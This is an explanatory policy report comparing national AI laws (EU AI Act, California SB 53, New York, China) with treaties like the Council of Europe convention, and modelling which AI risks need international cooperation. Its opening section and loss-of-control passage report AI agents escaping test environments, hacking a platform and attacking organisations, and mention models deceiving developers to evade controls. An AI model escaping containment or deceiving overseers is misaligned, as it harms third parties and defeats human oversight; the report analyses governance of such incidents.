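# National AI Regulation and International Treaties: Dividing the Work of Managing AI Risk

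## The two kinds of rule and what each now covers

National AI regulation is the law a government uses to control how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence on its territory. An AI treaty is a binding agreement between governments. Nearly all the rules now in force are national, or in Europe's case regional, yet a model built in one country can do damage in another within minutes. Governments therefore have to decide which AI risks they can handle at home and which they can only handle together.

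A current dispute in Brussels depends on that division. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Anthropic, an American rival, reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In both cases the attackers were AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and they had broken out of test environments. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked both firms in October whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU, and it plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission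 was still assessing the replies on 6 December.

California law may apply because both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, and EU law may apply because both sell models in Europe. If agents from one country attack servers in another, one might also expect a treaty to cover it. Which rule applies depends on some specific wording and on a few terms that need to be defined first.

### Terms

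A national regulation binds people and companies inside one legal system, and a regulator or court there can punish whoever breaks it. EU law works like national regulation in practice because, although the Union has 27 member states, its regulations apply to companies directly and the Commission can fine them. A treaty binds the states that join it under international law, but it seldom affects companies until each state passes or adapts a national law to carry it out, called an implementing law. A political commitment, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 or the Paris Call of November 2026, is a declaration or compact that governments sign without taking on any legal duty.

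A technical standard is an agreed, written method for measuring or doing something. The first one with legal weight under the EU's AI Act is EN 18286:2026, which describes how the provider of a high-risk AI system can run its quality management. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) explains that the standard is voluntary, but a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the Act's quality-management requirements. A provider that does not follow it has to show compliance some other way.

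Monitoring means collecting information on who is developing or running AI and on what goes wrong. Verification means checking that someone is keeping a rule, using evidence they cannot easily fake. A regulator that receives a list of a company's training runs is monitoring, and it begins to verify when it compares the list with the data centre's electricity records. Governments are short of both. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

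Compute is the processing power that goes into training or running a model. The unit for training is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every token (a fragment of a word) in the training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

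On that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training one with 400 billion parameters on the same text takes 3.6 × 10²⁵. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which extra legal duties apply. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP and California at 10²⁶, so the larger of these two models would face extra duties in the EU but not in California. Compute is an attractive measure because a company can calculate it before training starts. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, which compute doesn't measure, and this is presumably why Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define frontier AI by capability and set no figure.

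### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters, as The Next Web noted when the enforcement powers began. A general-purpose model is one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, follow a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based abroad must also appoint a representative in the EU. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists these duties alongside heavier ones for models "with systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do damage across the European market.

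The Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) presumes that a model has the "high impact capabilities" associated with systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can change this threshold as technology advances. Providers of models above it must test them, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it is stored on. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the ordinary tier's documentation requirements, unless they are classified as a systemic risk.

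Nothing in that list sets a limit on acceptable risk. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies may use to demonstrate compliance and under which each signatory defines its own risk tiers and its own criteria for accepting them. If a model fails those criteria, the company must restrict it, withdraw it or keep it off the market until it has added safeguards and reassessed the risk. The company must also give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of its risk framework within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office's leverage comes from being able to read the limits the company has set. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta had not as of May 2026.

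These duties began in August 2025, and the power to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the powers escalate. The AI Office can demand documents under Article 91. If those don't settle the matter, or if its scientific panel raises an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, using outside experts and requesting access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can then order the provider to comply or to reduce a risk, and in extreme cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding, much as it does in competition cases.

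artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent Alphabet, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. It is less clear how readily the Commission will use its powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the preferred first step, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Christoph also thinks the office is badly understaffed for its mandate.

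National authorities, rather than the AI Office, supervise most other AI systems on their own territory. The Act also bans some practices. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have covered systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers agents that escape from a test, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The argument against coverage is that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Article 55, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, supports the opposite reading because it requires a provider to assess systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use"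 of its model. Bloomberg's sources take a view close to this second reading and regard the escapes as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. On the wording alone, the answer seems to depend largely on which models the agents were running on. The research exemption applies to a model before its release, and it is hard to see how it could cover one that European customers were already using.

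### Three American states

The US Congress has not passed a comparable law. Apart from some federal executive action, the binding rules on frontier developers come from the states.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and leave employees free to raise safety concerns. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to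 $1 million per violation.

SB 53 is clearer than the European law on escaped agents in one respect. The framework a company publishes must cover risks from internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, so this duty applies even if the model is not on the market. The duty to report incidents is narrower. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. An escape that hurts nobody counts only if the model deceived its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

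New York's RAISE Act is similar in design to California's law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, on a shorter deadline than California's. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York rely mostly on what companies publish about themselves.

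Penalties differ greatly between the two sides of the Atlantic. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the main tier of the California law, and a negligible share for the largest. If these statutes work, they do so through publicity and the threat of later lawsuits. None of them requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model.

### China

China regulates AI through several binding instruments rather than a single act. Kyrychenko and colleagues list the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, and separate rules on recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (synthetic images, audio and text) and generative AI services. The generative AI rules, the Interim Measures of 2023, matter most for general-purpose models and bind anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained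 training data, keep prohibited content out of answers, and label synthetic images and video. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

Penalties come mainly from the older laws. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious breaches. Where no older law applies, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction or suspend the service. The Interim Measures do not cover companies and institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so here too the rule applies to the service rather than the training run.

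China's AI Safety Governance Framework, now at version 3.0, is guidance that lists risks and recommended responses, with no fines for ignoring it. Its first edition, in 2024, already included the possibility that AI systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and escape human control. Chinese officials and Western safety researchers therefore share at least some concerns, although China's binding law does little to address them.

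### The Council of Europe's convention

The first legally binding treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) calls it a product of ambition and compromise, and the compromises are evident in its text.

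The Council of Europe (2024) treaty places duties on states. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures so that AI respects human rights, privacy, equality and democratic processes, and so that people whose rights an AI system has violated can complain and obtain a remedy. A party must also have a system for identifying and reducing risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate". It must assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, though it need not impose one. Because a party may "maintain" existing measures, a state whose laws already meet these duties need not pass new ones. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that the treaty is not meant to create any new human rights.

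Negotiators evidently struggled to agree on private companies. The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to firms acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to them or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". According to the Explanatory Report, the second option need not involve legislation and can include voluntary measures. A government could therefore meet its treaty duty over the private AI industry with something like a code of conduct, provided that this addresses the risks. The declarations on the Dutch government's register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, already differ. Norway will apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act,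 which it passed before signing the treaty, so the treaty changes rather little for companies in Europe.

The Convention exempts national defence entirely. A state also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and the state's own democratic institutions. The Convention does cover ordinary police work, and it covers dual-use systems in so far as their intended purposes lie outside national security. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If an agent broke out of a test and read strangers' private files, the testing would plausibly lose this exemption, but it might not if the agent only stole computing time.

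Enforcement is light. The treaty provides for no court or fines, and any party can leave on a little over three months' notice. Each party must set up an independent national oversight body and report on its progress within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The parties meet in a conference that can make recommendations, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

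The Convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories and one ratification, which the EU deposited on 15 May. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists no new signatures or ratifications in early November. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so the treaty still needs three ratifications from member states and one more from any signatory. Had the last of these four arrived on 15 December, the treaty would have taken effect on 1 April 2027. The United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have signed, but China has not.

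Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose. But signing takes little effort, and governments immediately get credit for supporting the agreement. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, takes up the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's description of the AI convention as "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but for now works mainly as a signal. Ratifying it takes parliamentary time and would also start up the conference of the parties, which might gradually build shared expectations about what the vague clauses require. Portfolio suggests that governments are cautious partly because of this prospect.

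### What no treaty covers

No treaty in force limits the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The ratifications the Convention still lacks would not change that, because it concerns AI's effects on rights and democratic institutions and does not cover most research before release. It also sets no limit on capability or compute and does not let states inspect each other's laboratories.

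National laws leave gaps. The European Commission can order a dangerous model off the European market, but the company may still train and run it in another country. California can penalise developers for breaking the frameworks they publish, but the developers choose what those frameworks contain. A laboratory that trains a model in a country without such laws and uses it only internally may break no AI-specific rule, national or international, however capable the model is.

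In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution calling for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*). Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections of their civilian nuclear programmes. The resolution is not binding, and no government has yet accepted similar obligations for AI.

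## Sorting risks: which ones can a country handle alone?

The lack of a treaty matters only where national law falls short. A biased hiring tool in Lyon harms job applicants there, and French and EU authorities can deal with the employer who uses it. But a model that helps someone start an epidemic could harm people everywhere, and the only government able to intervene in time may be on another continent.

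Experts disagree about how many AI risks a country can handle alone. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a guide from a French AI safety centre, says individual countries cannot effectively regulate AI within their own borders, because developers elsewhere could still build dangerous systems and each government fears that its companies will fall behind if it alone is strict. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that the United States could deal with most AI issues through its own state and federal institutions if it wanted to. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a country's ability to handle a risk alone depends on the country as well as the risk. Companies build most frontier models in the United States, so an American law reaches most of the developers that matter. Many other countries depend on technologies they neither develop nor fully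 control, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out, and the same law passed in one of them might change very little.

Agreement between countries also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments give up some sovereignty, have less room to experiment or adapt rules to local conditions, and may negotiate for years with others whose priorities differ. National law is therefore a reasonable default unless there is a specific reason to handle a risk internationally.

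### Four reasons to go beyond national law

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, identify four factors that give states a reason to act together:

- Cross-border harm. If foreigners suffer much of the damage, the government that could prevent it has too little reason to pay for doing so.
- Regulatory arbitrage. A strict rule may move an activity abroad instead of stopping it. *AI regulation*, which models this as a game, has companies choose between adapting and evading, after which the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its rule across borders.
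- Uneven capacity to govern. Some governments lack the staff or technical skill to supervise AI, and their weakness can expose everyone else.
- The need for compatible rules, or interoperability. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for shared technical protocols, warns that one country may class a system as low risk and another as high risk, so that its developer has to repeat the same assessments.

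Dennis and colleagues applied these factors to nine areas of AI policy. They found strong benefits from international action in five: oversight of compute providers, content provenance, model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the study's partners, concludes that governments should handle those four nationally or with less international involvement.

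These factors may explain why the first five areas score highly. Arbitrage is the main worry with a record-keeping rule for compute providers, because a developer can avoid the rule by renting processing power in another country over the internet. Content provenance means attaching evidence of origin to an image, recording or text. It depends on compatibility, because a mark that software adds in Korea is little use if platforms in Brazil can't read it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) therefore proposes a global network for tracing AI-generated content, with shared databases.

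Few governments have the capacity to run demanding model evaluations, and fifty regulators testing the same model separately would waste the time of the few people who know how. Incident monitoring matters across borders because a report from one country warns the rest. Other countries got no such warning when China kept the SARS outbreak secret. This broke no international rule, since the regulations of the time required reports only of plague, cholera and yellow fever. Gomez and Machado argue in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that governments can design thresholds to identify the AI incidents that several countries need to contain together. Most incidents would then stay with national regulators.

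Risk management protocols are the procedures a company uses to identify and reduce the risks of its models. If countries share a protocol, developers don't have to follow several and can less easily choose the laxest. A shared protocol can also help products spread. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) expect coordinated regulation to reduce obstacles to innovation.

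Of the low scores, the one for bias mitigation is the easiest to defend, because the harm falls mostly where someone uses the system and countries differ over what counts as unfair. The Bennett School's *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) describes "functional equivalence", in which different institutions achieve similar results. For example, the EU relies on legal compliance to reduce bias, while the Southeast Asian association ASEAN uses a different approach. Some cooperation could still help. *Position* calls for shared, machine-readable descriptions of risk, which would let regulators compare systems while keeping their own laws, but it also warns that standards can shut out small firms and poorer countries if compliance is expensive.

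The low score for data privacy is more contested. *AI Governance Day*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, lists privacy and cross-border data flows among the issues that governments might regulate internationally, along with warfare and human rights. Privacy may mean different things in the two lists. For example, a hospital's handling of its records is a domestic matter until it sends them abroad.

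Data provenance, the record of where training data came from, also seems to be a mostly national issue when the goal is to protect copyright or privacy. It would matter more under a treaty that limited training, because the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the origin of training data among the things inspectors could check now or soon.

### The puzzle of chip distribution

The low score for chips is surprising, because training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, and these cross several borders before they reach a data centre. One argument for the score is that a single government has already acted with worldwide effect. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) describe how the rules applied to American-made chip equipment anywhere in the world. A state with that much power doesn't need a treaty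 to decide who gets chips, and may well prefer not to have one.

But the United States had help enforcing the controls from the Netherlands and Japan, which hold key points in the chip supply chain, according to CeSIA. Exports to third countries matter too. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that large-scale smuggling would continue if Washington removed most controls on exports to countries other than China.

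Other weaknesses in the controls had little to do with a lack of international agreement. Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, kept selling slightly slower chips to Chinese customers. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* cites the Commerce Department's finding that these were nearly as good for training AI models. The problem was the limits set by the American rule, which a treaty would not have changed. A treaty also would not have stopped the Chinese company DeepSeek from building competitive models with limited hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes this as part of a wider trend, in which developers improve models through better algorithms and design as well as more computing power.

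The verdict therefore seems about right for a government that wants to keep chips from a rival, although even that government needs a few allies. It seems wrong for governments that want to limit what everyone trains, because one large chip producer outside an agreement could undo it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would turn today's export controls into a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* (If Anyone Builds It), part of a draft treaty to restrict AI development, also relies on monitoring chip production and preventing smuggling.

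### What kind of cooperation a risk needs

The four factors are more useful for deciding whether to seek an agreement than for deciding what it should do. The economist Scott Barrett's classification of global public goods, from *Why Cooperate?* (2007), helps with the second decision. Global public goods are benefits that reach every country, including those that contributed nothing, and that one country can enjoy without leaving less for the others. Protection from an AI-assisted epidemic would be one.

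Some of these goods need only a single best effort, which one country or a small group can make for everyone. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, gives the example of a missile system to deflect an asteroid. A reliable test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen would be similar, since regulators everywhere could use it once one institute had developed it. According to Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), someone will probably supply such a good if the country that benefits most gains more than the entire cost, as the United States did with polio vaccines. When no country would benefit enough to pay for the good alone, several can share the cost, as governments did for the physics laboratory CERN.

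For a weakest-link good, everyone's protection depends on the country that does least. Polio eradication fails if a single country lets the virus circulate. Barrett doubts that a treaty suits such goods, because states can stay out of a treaty and eradication needs every state. Money and technical help for struggling countries may achieve more.

Aggregate-effort goods, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, depend on the total that all countries contribute. Each government is tempted to leave the cost to others, but an agreement can succeed without all of them. Once enough countries had joined the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, it imposed trade sanctions on those that stayed out. Anomaly explains that the sanctions discouraged free-riding and assured members that others would do their part. It also helped that the chemicals had cheap substitutes,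 whereas clean energy was expensive at the time.

Barrett's remaining categories are mutual restraint, in which states agree not to do something, such as test nuclear weapons, and coordination, in which they agree on what to do, typically by adopting a common standard. Coordination is usually easier to sustain. Once enough countries have adopted a common technology, the rest may benefit from following, in which case no enforcement is needed. Restraint is harder because a country may gain from being the only one to break the rule.

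Many real problems fall between these categories. Arce and Sandler's *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) analyses "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest effort matters most, and "better-shot" goods, where the largest does. In both cases, the other efforts still count. The paper's examples include the control of computer viruses.

### Five countries: an illustrative example

Two risks that look equally global can need different agreements. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose five equal countries are each deciding whether to require a safeguard from their AI developers.

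Suppose a safeguard costs the country that adopts it 10 and prevents harm of 40 that would otherwise be shared equally by all five countries. Each country's share of the benefit is 8.

One country acts alone: 8 − 10 = −2

All five act: (5 × 8) − 10 = 30 each

All five countries do well if they all act, but each has a reason not to. A country that stays out while the other four act gets 4 × 8 = 32 without contributing anything, compared with 30 if it joins them. Reassurance doesn't help, because a country that fully trusts the others still gains by staying out. It needs an incentive worth more than 2, such as a payment, access to a market or a trade penalty.

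The other countries must also be willing to carry out any penalty they threaten. If the four punished the fifth by dropping their own safeguards, each of them would lose its entire gain of 22, so the fifth could safely ignore the threat. Barrett observed the same problem in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which other countries were willing to implement even after the United States refused to join.

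Shared harm still has some advantages for negotiators. Even a partial agreement is worthwhile, since two countries acting together gain 6 each. A country that expects to suffer more than a quarter of the harm gains even by acting alone, because its share of the prevented harm exceeds the cost of 10. So national law may be enough when the country that can prevent a harm is also its main victim.

Now take an all-or-nothing case. The safeguard still costs 10, but each country faces a harm of 40, and they avert it only if all five act. If p is the chance that the other four all act, then acting pays when:

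40p − 10 > 0, so p > 25%

If the other four decide independently, and each acts with probability q, then p = q⁴ and q must exceed about 71%. A country that is sure the others will act has no reason to stay out, because it would save 10 and suffer 40. Because the obstacle is doubt about the others, the countries need reassurance, for instance from inspections or from records of computing power that outsiders can check.

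A partial agreement is worthless here, since four countries that act without the fifth lose 10 each. If the fifth is willing but too poor, the others could cover its cost for 2.5 each and still gain 27.5 each overall. Agreement is harder in large groups. With twenty countries instead of five, each would need to be about 93% confident in each of the others, assuming they decide independently. If the others all tend to follow the same great power, confidence in that one government may be enough.

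The requirement rises if breaking the rule also brings a gain of 15, perhaps because a country's companies pull ahead of their rivals. Acting then pays only when:

40p − 10 > 15, so p > 62.5%

If countries decide independently, each needs to be about 89% confident that each of the others will comply. Inspections that raised confidence from 70% to 90% would be just enough, making compliance worth 16.2 on average against 15 for cheating. If cheating were worth more than 30, no amount of confidence would be enough, because even a country certain that the others would comply would do better by cheating. The agreement would then need incentives as well as reassurance.

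### Applying the test

A government can put these ideas to work by asking five questions about a risk:

1. How much of the harm would fall on this country? If preventing it costs less than the harm avoided at home, a national law is worth passing whatever others do.
2. Can the country's law reach those who cause the harm, and can its regulators check what they do? If not, it needs help from wherever they operate.
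3. Does protection depend on the total effort or on the least careful country? A problem of total effort needs incentives, and a weakest link needs reassurance and practical help.
4. Would anyone profit from being the only one to break the rule? The larger the profit, the more an agreement needs verification and penalties.
5. Would the rule work better if other countries used the same one? If that is the only reason for going abroad, a technical standard may be enough.

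The table applies the test to seven risks. The last five are hard cases because their classification depends on facts that are uncertain or changing.

| Risk | Where it belongs | Type of good | Work for national law | Work for an international instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | National | Mostly domestic, with some coordination | Ban unlawful bias and give victims a remedy | Optional standard for measuring bias |
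| Fraud and deepfakes | Both | Coordination, plus aggregate effort against criminals | Punish fraud and set duties for platforms | Provenance standard and a treaty on police cooperation |
| Cyberattack (hard case) | Both | Weaker link; mutual restraint if states attack | Secure networks and the testing of AI agents | Shared alerts and joint investigations |
| Biological misuse (hard case) | Both | Weakest link among countries with capable developers | Require safeguards on models and checks on laboratory suppliers | Common minimum safeguards, with help for weaker regulators |
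| Loss of control (hard case) | Both, and more international as the possible harm grows | Aggregate effort if damage is limited, weakest link if it is catastrophic | Require containment, including for models in internal use | Agreed limits with verification |
| Military use (hard case) | International | Mutual restraint | Set rules for the country's own forces | Reciprocal limits that rivals can check |
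| Racing between developers (hard case) | National within a country, international between countries | Mutual restraint | Bind all domestic developers to the same minimum | Reciprocal limits with verification and penalties |

Discrimination would require more international action if many governments found they could not inspect the foreign systems their employers and banks had bought. Even if their laws were good, these governments would need outside technical help or a shared test to apply them.

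Deepfakes are synthetic images, recordings or videos that imitate real people. In a typical deepfake fraud, the victim and the bank are in one country and the criminal is in another. National law can make banks and platforms act, but catching the criminal requires help from foreign police and evidence that a court will accept. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* points to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime as a model for such cooperation. If domestic checks stopped nearly all the fake calls and payments, the victim's country would depend much less on foreign police.

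Cyberattacks by criminals raise similar problems, but attacks by governments are harder to deal with. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) observe in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that cyber weapons get most of their value from secrecy. Inspectors can count explosives without making them less effective, but a rival that has seen a list of digital weapons can defend against them. A government can therefore share alerts about criminals while refusing any inspection of its own cyber weapons.

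Whether a country can manage biological misuse alone depends largely on how widely the dangerous capability has spread. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a related case from chemistry, in which researchers at a small American drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and within hours had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. If only a few companies in two countries have models that can give comparable help with pathogens, those two governments can manage most of the risk. If many countries have such developers, everyone's protection depends on the least careful one. Once anyone can download such a model, no agreement can recall the copies. National governments would then have more to do again, because the remaining defences include disease surveillance and checks on laboratory suppliers.

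People disagree about whether a country can handle loss of control alone, mainly because they disagree about how bad it could get. The AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026 did limited damage, and existing authorities can investigate and punish incidents on that scale. If a single escaped model could cause a global catastrophe, the risk would resemble the all-or-nothing case, and any country able to build such a model could be the weakest link. A country with frontier developers would still have strong reasons to regulate them, since its own people would be among the victims, but its laws would not protect its people from a model that escaped from a laboratory abroad. Better evidence about what an uncontrolled model could do would settle more of this dispute than further argument about institutions.

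Governments that want to limit military AI are asking their rivals to give up something valuable. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. This is discouraging, especially since cheap substitutes helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. They also note that great powers have not accepted inspections as intrusive as the nuclear inspections that smaller states undergo. Military AI would be easier to limit if a safer system could do the same job, or if inspectors could confirm compliance without learning secrets.

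Racing, in which developers cut back on safety work to get ahead, is partly a domestic problem. After ChatGPT's success, Google said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to accept, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Google and OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, were both in California, so one American law could have held them to the same minimum. When countries compete, the same researchers expect national standards to work better for the use of AI than for its development, where each government worries about falling behind. Existing international bodies offer little help, because most lack the enforcement powers to constrain the leading states and companies, according to another Chatham House analysis.

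The size of the lead also matters. A government whose developers were two years ahead could slow them for several months without a treaty and still be in front. If they were only a few weeks ahead, it would probably want its rivals to slow down too.

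## How far one country's rules reach

A government acting alone can affect companies and users in other countries. It can set conditions for selling in its market, impose duties on companies based at home, restrict exports of chips and models, or regulate compute providers (companies that rent out data-centre capacity). Its options depend mostly on whether the country has customers, developers, scarce technology or data centres.

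### Four ways to reach abroad

Any country can decide what companies may sell on its territory, so conditions on market access are the most widely available way to regulate foreign developers. The EU's AI Act relies on them. They work best for large, rich markets, because a company can leave a small one without losing much revenue. They don't stop the developer from training or selling the model elsewhere.

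A government can regulate more of the development process when the developer is based in its own country. It can require the developer to test and secure a model long before anyone buys it, and its courts can compel managers to hand over documents. Only countries with developers can do this, which for frontier models mostly means the United States and China. Duties imposed by the United States would not cover a laboratory in China.

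Export controls suit a country that makes something others need and can't easily replace. American controls can still apply after a product leaves the country, because sending it from one foreign country to another is a "reexport" that may need its own licence. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as a "deemed export". The controls stop working when buyers find other suppliers, or when the exporting country decides it wants the sales. In December 2025 President Trump announced that his administration would license sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip, to China. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* argues that strict controls may fail while needlessly shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. *AI and the American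 Dream*, US Senate testimony by former White House official Feith (2026), defends the controls as important to keeping America's lead. The disagreement is partly about timing, because a short lead is worth much more if AI far beyond human ability is close.

A foreign developer that can't import chips may be able to rent them over the internet. The Commerce Department long held that using software through the cloud was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items. A country could also narrow the gap by requiring compute providers to check who their customers are and to refuse or report some of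 them. It can impose these duties on data centres on its territory and on cloud companies based there, but they don't cover developers who own their chips or rent them elsewhere.

### Comply, evade or leave

How far a rule reaches also depends on how companies respond to it. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold summarise the model in their article *AI regulation* as a sequence of decisions:

1. A government decides whether to regulate. It may choose not to because the harm seems small, enforcement is expensive, or the industry has captured the regulator, so that it serves companies instead of the public.
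2. If there is a rule, each company complies with it or evades it.
3. If a company evades the rule, the regulator tolerates this or steps up enforcement, for example by applying the law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
4. A company facing tougher enforcement can still leave the market.

A country may therefore end up with no regulation, with compliance, with a mixture of compliance and evasion, or without some of the products.

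Invented figures help to explain who can use the model, which has none of its own. Suppose a company earns €400 million a year in a market, complying would cost €100 million, and the fine for evasion is €900 million.

Comply: 400 − 100 = 300

Evade: 400 − 900p, where p is the chance of a fine

Leave: 0

Evasion pays only if p is below about 11%, so a competent regulator can expect compliance. Suppose a smaller country passes the same rule, and the company earns only €40 million there. The company would lose €60 million by complying, however large the fine for evasion, so it will leave if the country enforces the rule well.

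A company that must follow a strict rule in one market may apply it everywhere if keeping two versions of a product would cost more. The rule then spreads without a treaty, which is known as the Brussels effect. Apple, for example, recently switched to USB-C chargers worldwide after an EU mandate. The evidence for this effect in AI is weaker. Lancieri and colleagues report that Meta and Apple have released some of their newest models late in Europe, or not at all, and blamed unclear law. Withholding an online service from one region is probably much easier than running two production lines for phones. Rules about how a company trains and secures a model may spread more readily than rules about the model's answers, because the company would have to train a second model to follow the former in only one market.

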